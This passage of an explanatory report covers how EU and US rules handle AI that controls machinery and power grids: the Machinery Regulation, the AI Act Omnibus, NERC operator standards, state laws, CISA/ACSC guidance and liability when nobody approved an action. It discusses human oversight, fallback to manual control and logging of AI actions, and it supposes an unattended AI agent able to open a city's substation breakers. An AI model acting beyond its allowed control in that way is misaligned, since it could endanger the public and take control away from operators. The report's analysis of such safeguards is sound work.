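Factory and warehouse machines come under a separate EU law, the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the existing directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the German testing company TÜV NORD. The regulation excludes high-voltage switchgear and transformers, so it has little to do with how a grid company switches its lines.

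Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, lists six categories of machinery that need assessment by an outside body. Two involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in to provide safety functions. A learned system that stops a robot arm when somebody comes near could be an example. If a conventional light barrier stops the arm and the learned system only plans its movements, these two categories shouldn't apply. That gives manufacturers another reason to keep AI out of their safety functions. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network that stops learning before the machine is sold.

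The Machinery Regulation doesn't require anybody to approve a machine's movements. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Software that provides a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, which the manufacturer may have to show to the authorities. For self-driving machines, the regulation describes supervision as remote and "not continuous". The supervisor receives alerts and can give limited orders, such as to stop.

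EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains to manufacturers that the Omnibus removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In a *Joint industry position*, manufacturers had also asked for outside assessment of machine-learning safety functions to be delayed by at least 24 months. The Omnibus didn't include this delay, so assessments could begin about 18 months before the new AI requirements apply.

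Consumer and industry groups disagree about the Omnibus. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that BEUC, a European consumer organisation, thinks the Omnibus creates "dangerous loopholes" by removing critical AI systems from the rules. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, welcomed the exemption for machinery. The exemption won't necessarily reduce protection for workers and consumers, because the Commission has to keep that protection consistent with the AI Act, but the outcome depends on the requirements the Commission writes.

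### Certified operators and state laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the AI Act, but NERC's reliability standards are mandatory on the high-voltage grid. One of them, PER-003, requires companies that run the transmission grid or balance electricity supply and demand in an area to staff their real-time control positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. Operators get the certificate by passing an exam. A transmission company therefore can't run its control room with software alone.

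The certified operators don't have to approve every action, so automatic generation control is still allowed. The standard doesn't cover factories, warehouses or most local distribution networks.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computers, but it also covers AI that controls critical infrastructure. A company that uses such a system must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency. The act doesn't require a human operator or set a limit on accidents, so its effect depends on the quality of each company's policy.

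New York is still finding out how its utilities use AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the state's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to list all their uses of AI within 60 days, or by about 16 November. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks.

The order's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Read literally, this could include an economic dispatch program that a utility has used for decades. A broad list is a sensible start, because regulators can't assess systems they don't know about. The list will be more useful if utilities say which systems act without human approval, since software that examines drone photographs of trees poses different risks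 from software that operates switches.

### The December 2025 guidance

The most direct official advice on human approval comes from CISA and ASD's ACSC, and it is voluntary. Their guidance for operators of critical infrastructure states that it doesn't impose requirements or override existing law. It gives three pieces of advice about control:

- Operators should limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays.
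- AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".
- Any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

The first point doesn't rule out unattended AI. The NSA (2025), a US intelligence agency that helped write the guidance, summarises that point as advice to include a human in the loop for critical decisions. The distillation controller at Yokkaichi, which kept its conventional alarms and interlocks, seems compatible with this advice, but an unattended AI agent that could open the breakers of a city's substations would not be.

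The reference to delays is slightly confusing, because asking a person usually slows a decision. If an AI system is too slow to protect a power line, human approval won't help, and a conventional relay should protect the line instead.

The agencies also advise companies to check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. Sending an AI system data from the control network is safer than giving it permanent access to that network. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so buyers should ask suppliers to disclose this and to let buyers disable the AI.

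The agencies add that current AI standards are mostly designed for ordinary computer systems, not operational technology. This is a problem for laws like Montana's, because a company could follow a general framework carefully and still miss a hazard specific to its plant.

### Requiring a person or requiring a result

NERC's standards include both kinds of rule. PER-003 requires qualified people in the control room. PRC-006, the standard on automatic load shedding, does not require anyone to approve the disconnections, but it does set a performance requirement. In simulations where generation in an isolated part of the grid falls up to 25% short of demand, the scheme must disconnect enough customers to keep the frequency within set limits.

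A rule that requires a human operator is easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to check the staff rota and the certificates. It also means somebody with authority is present when something happens that the rules don't cover. But a company can comply by employing an operator who has too little time or information to help.

A rule that requires a result lets companies use whatever method works best, including one that acts faster than people can. Regulators can easily check frequent results, such as how many minutes customers spend without power. They can't wait for enough rare disasters to measure, so they have to rely on simulations or arguments such as safety cases, which may leave out a disaster like the high-voltage collapse in Spain.

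Rules that require a specific result suit very fast actions such as load shedding. Work such as restoring a grid is better suited to rules that require people, because nobody can specify the right result in advance. Article 14 is a compromise between the two. It requires that a person have the means to intervene, but it can't ensure that they will do so in time.

### Who is liable if nobody approved the action?

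A court can't fine a computer program or order it to pay compensation, so it has to look at the people and companies involved. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that handing decisions to autonomous systems makes it less clear how responsibility is divided among designers, operators and infrastructure owners.

Suppose the feeder software reconnects a line too early and injures a passer-by touching a fallen wire. The distribution company may be liable if it used the software in conditions it wasn't designed for, or ignored earlier warnings. The supplier may be liable if the software was defective. If an operator at the company had approved the command, the company would usually still be liable, because employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work. Human approval therefore does little to protect the company from a claim, although it may give the company somebody to blame,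 as Elish describes.

In the EU, a directive on product liability covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, including software and AI. Injured people have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the harm too difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, but not a factory's lost production, where compensation depends on contracts and national law. The Commission also proposed common rules for fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew them in 2025. Companies that break the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can face large fines, but these don't compensate the victims.

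In the United States, liability mostly depends on state law, and electricity companies often have special protection. In New York, Con Edison's terms of service made it liable for power cuts only if it had been grossly negligent. A jury found the company grossly negligent in the city's 1977 blackout, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict in 1981. The evidence included an operator's failure to disconnect some customers in time to save the rest. But in 1985 the same court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs during the blackout. His landlord bought the electricity for the stairs, so the court held that Con Edison owed the tenant no duty there.

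The case shows that keeping a person in charge can also create liability. If a decision must be made faster than people can make it, and reliable automation is available, a company that leaves it to an operator may have to explain why it didn't automate the decision.

Companies can reduce disputes by agreeing beforehand who is responsible for the data, the model, its limits and its maintenance. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this and advise logging an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, it may be impossible to show afterwards whether the software or an operator sent a command that caused harm.
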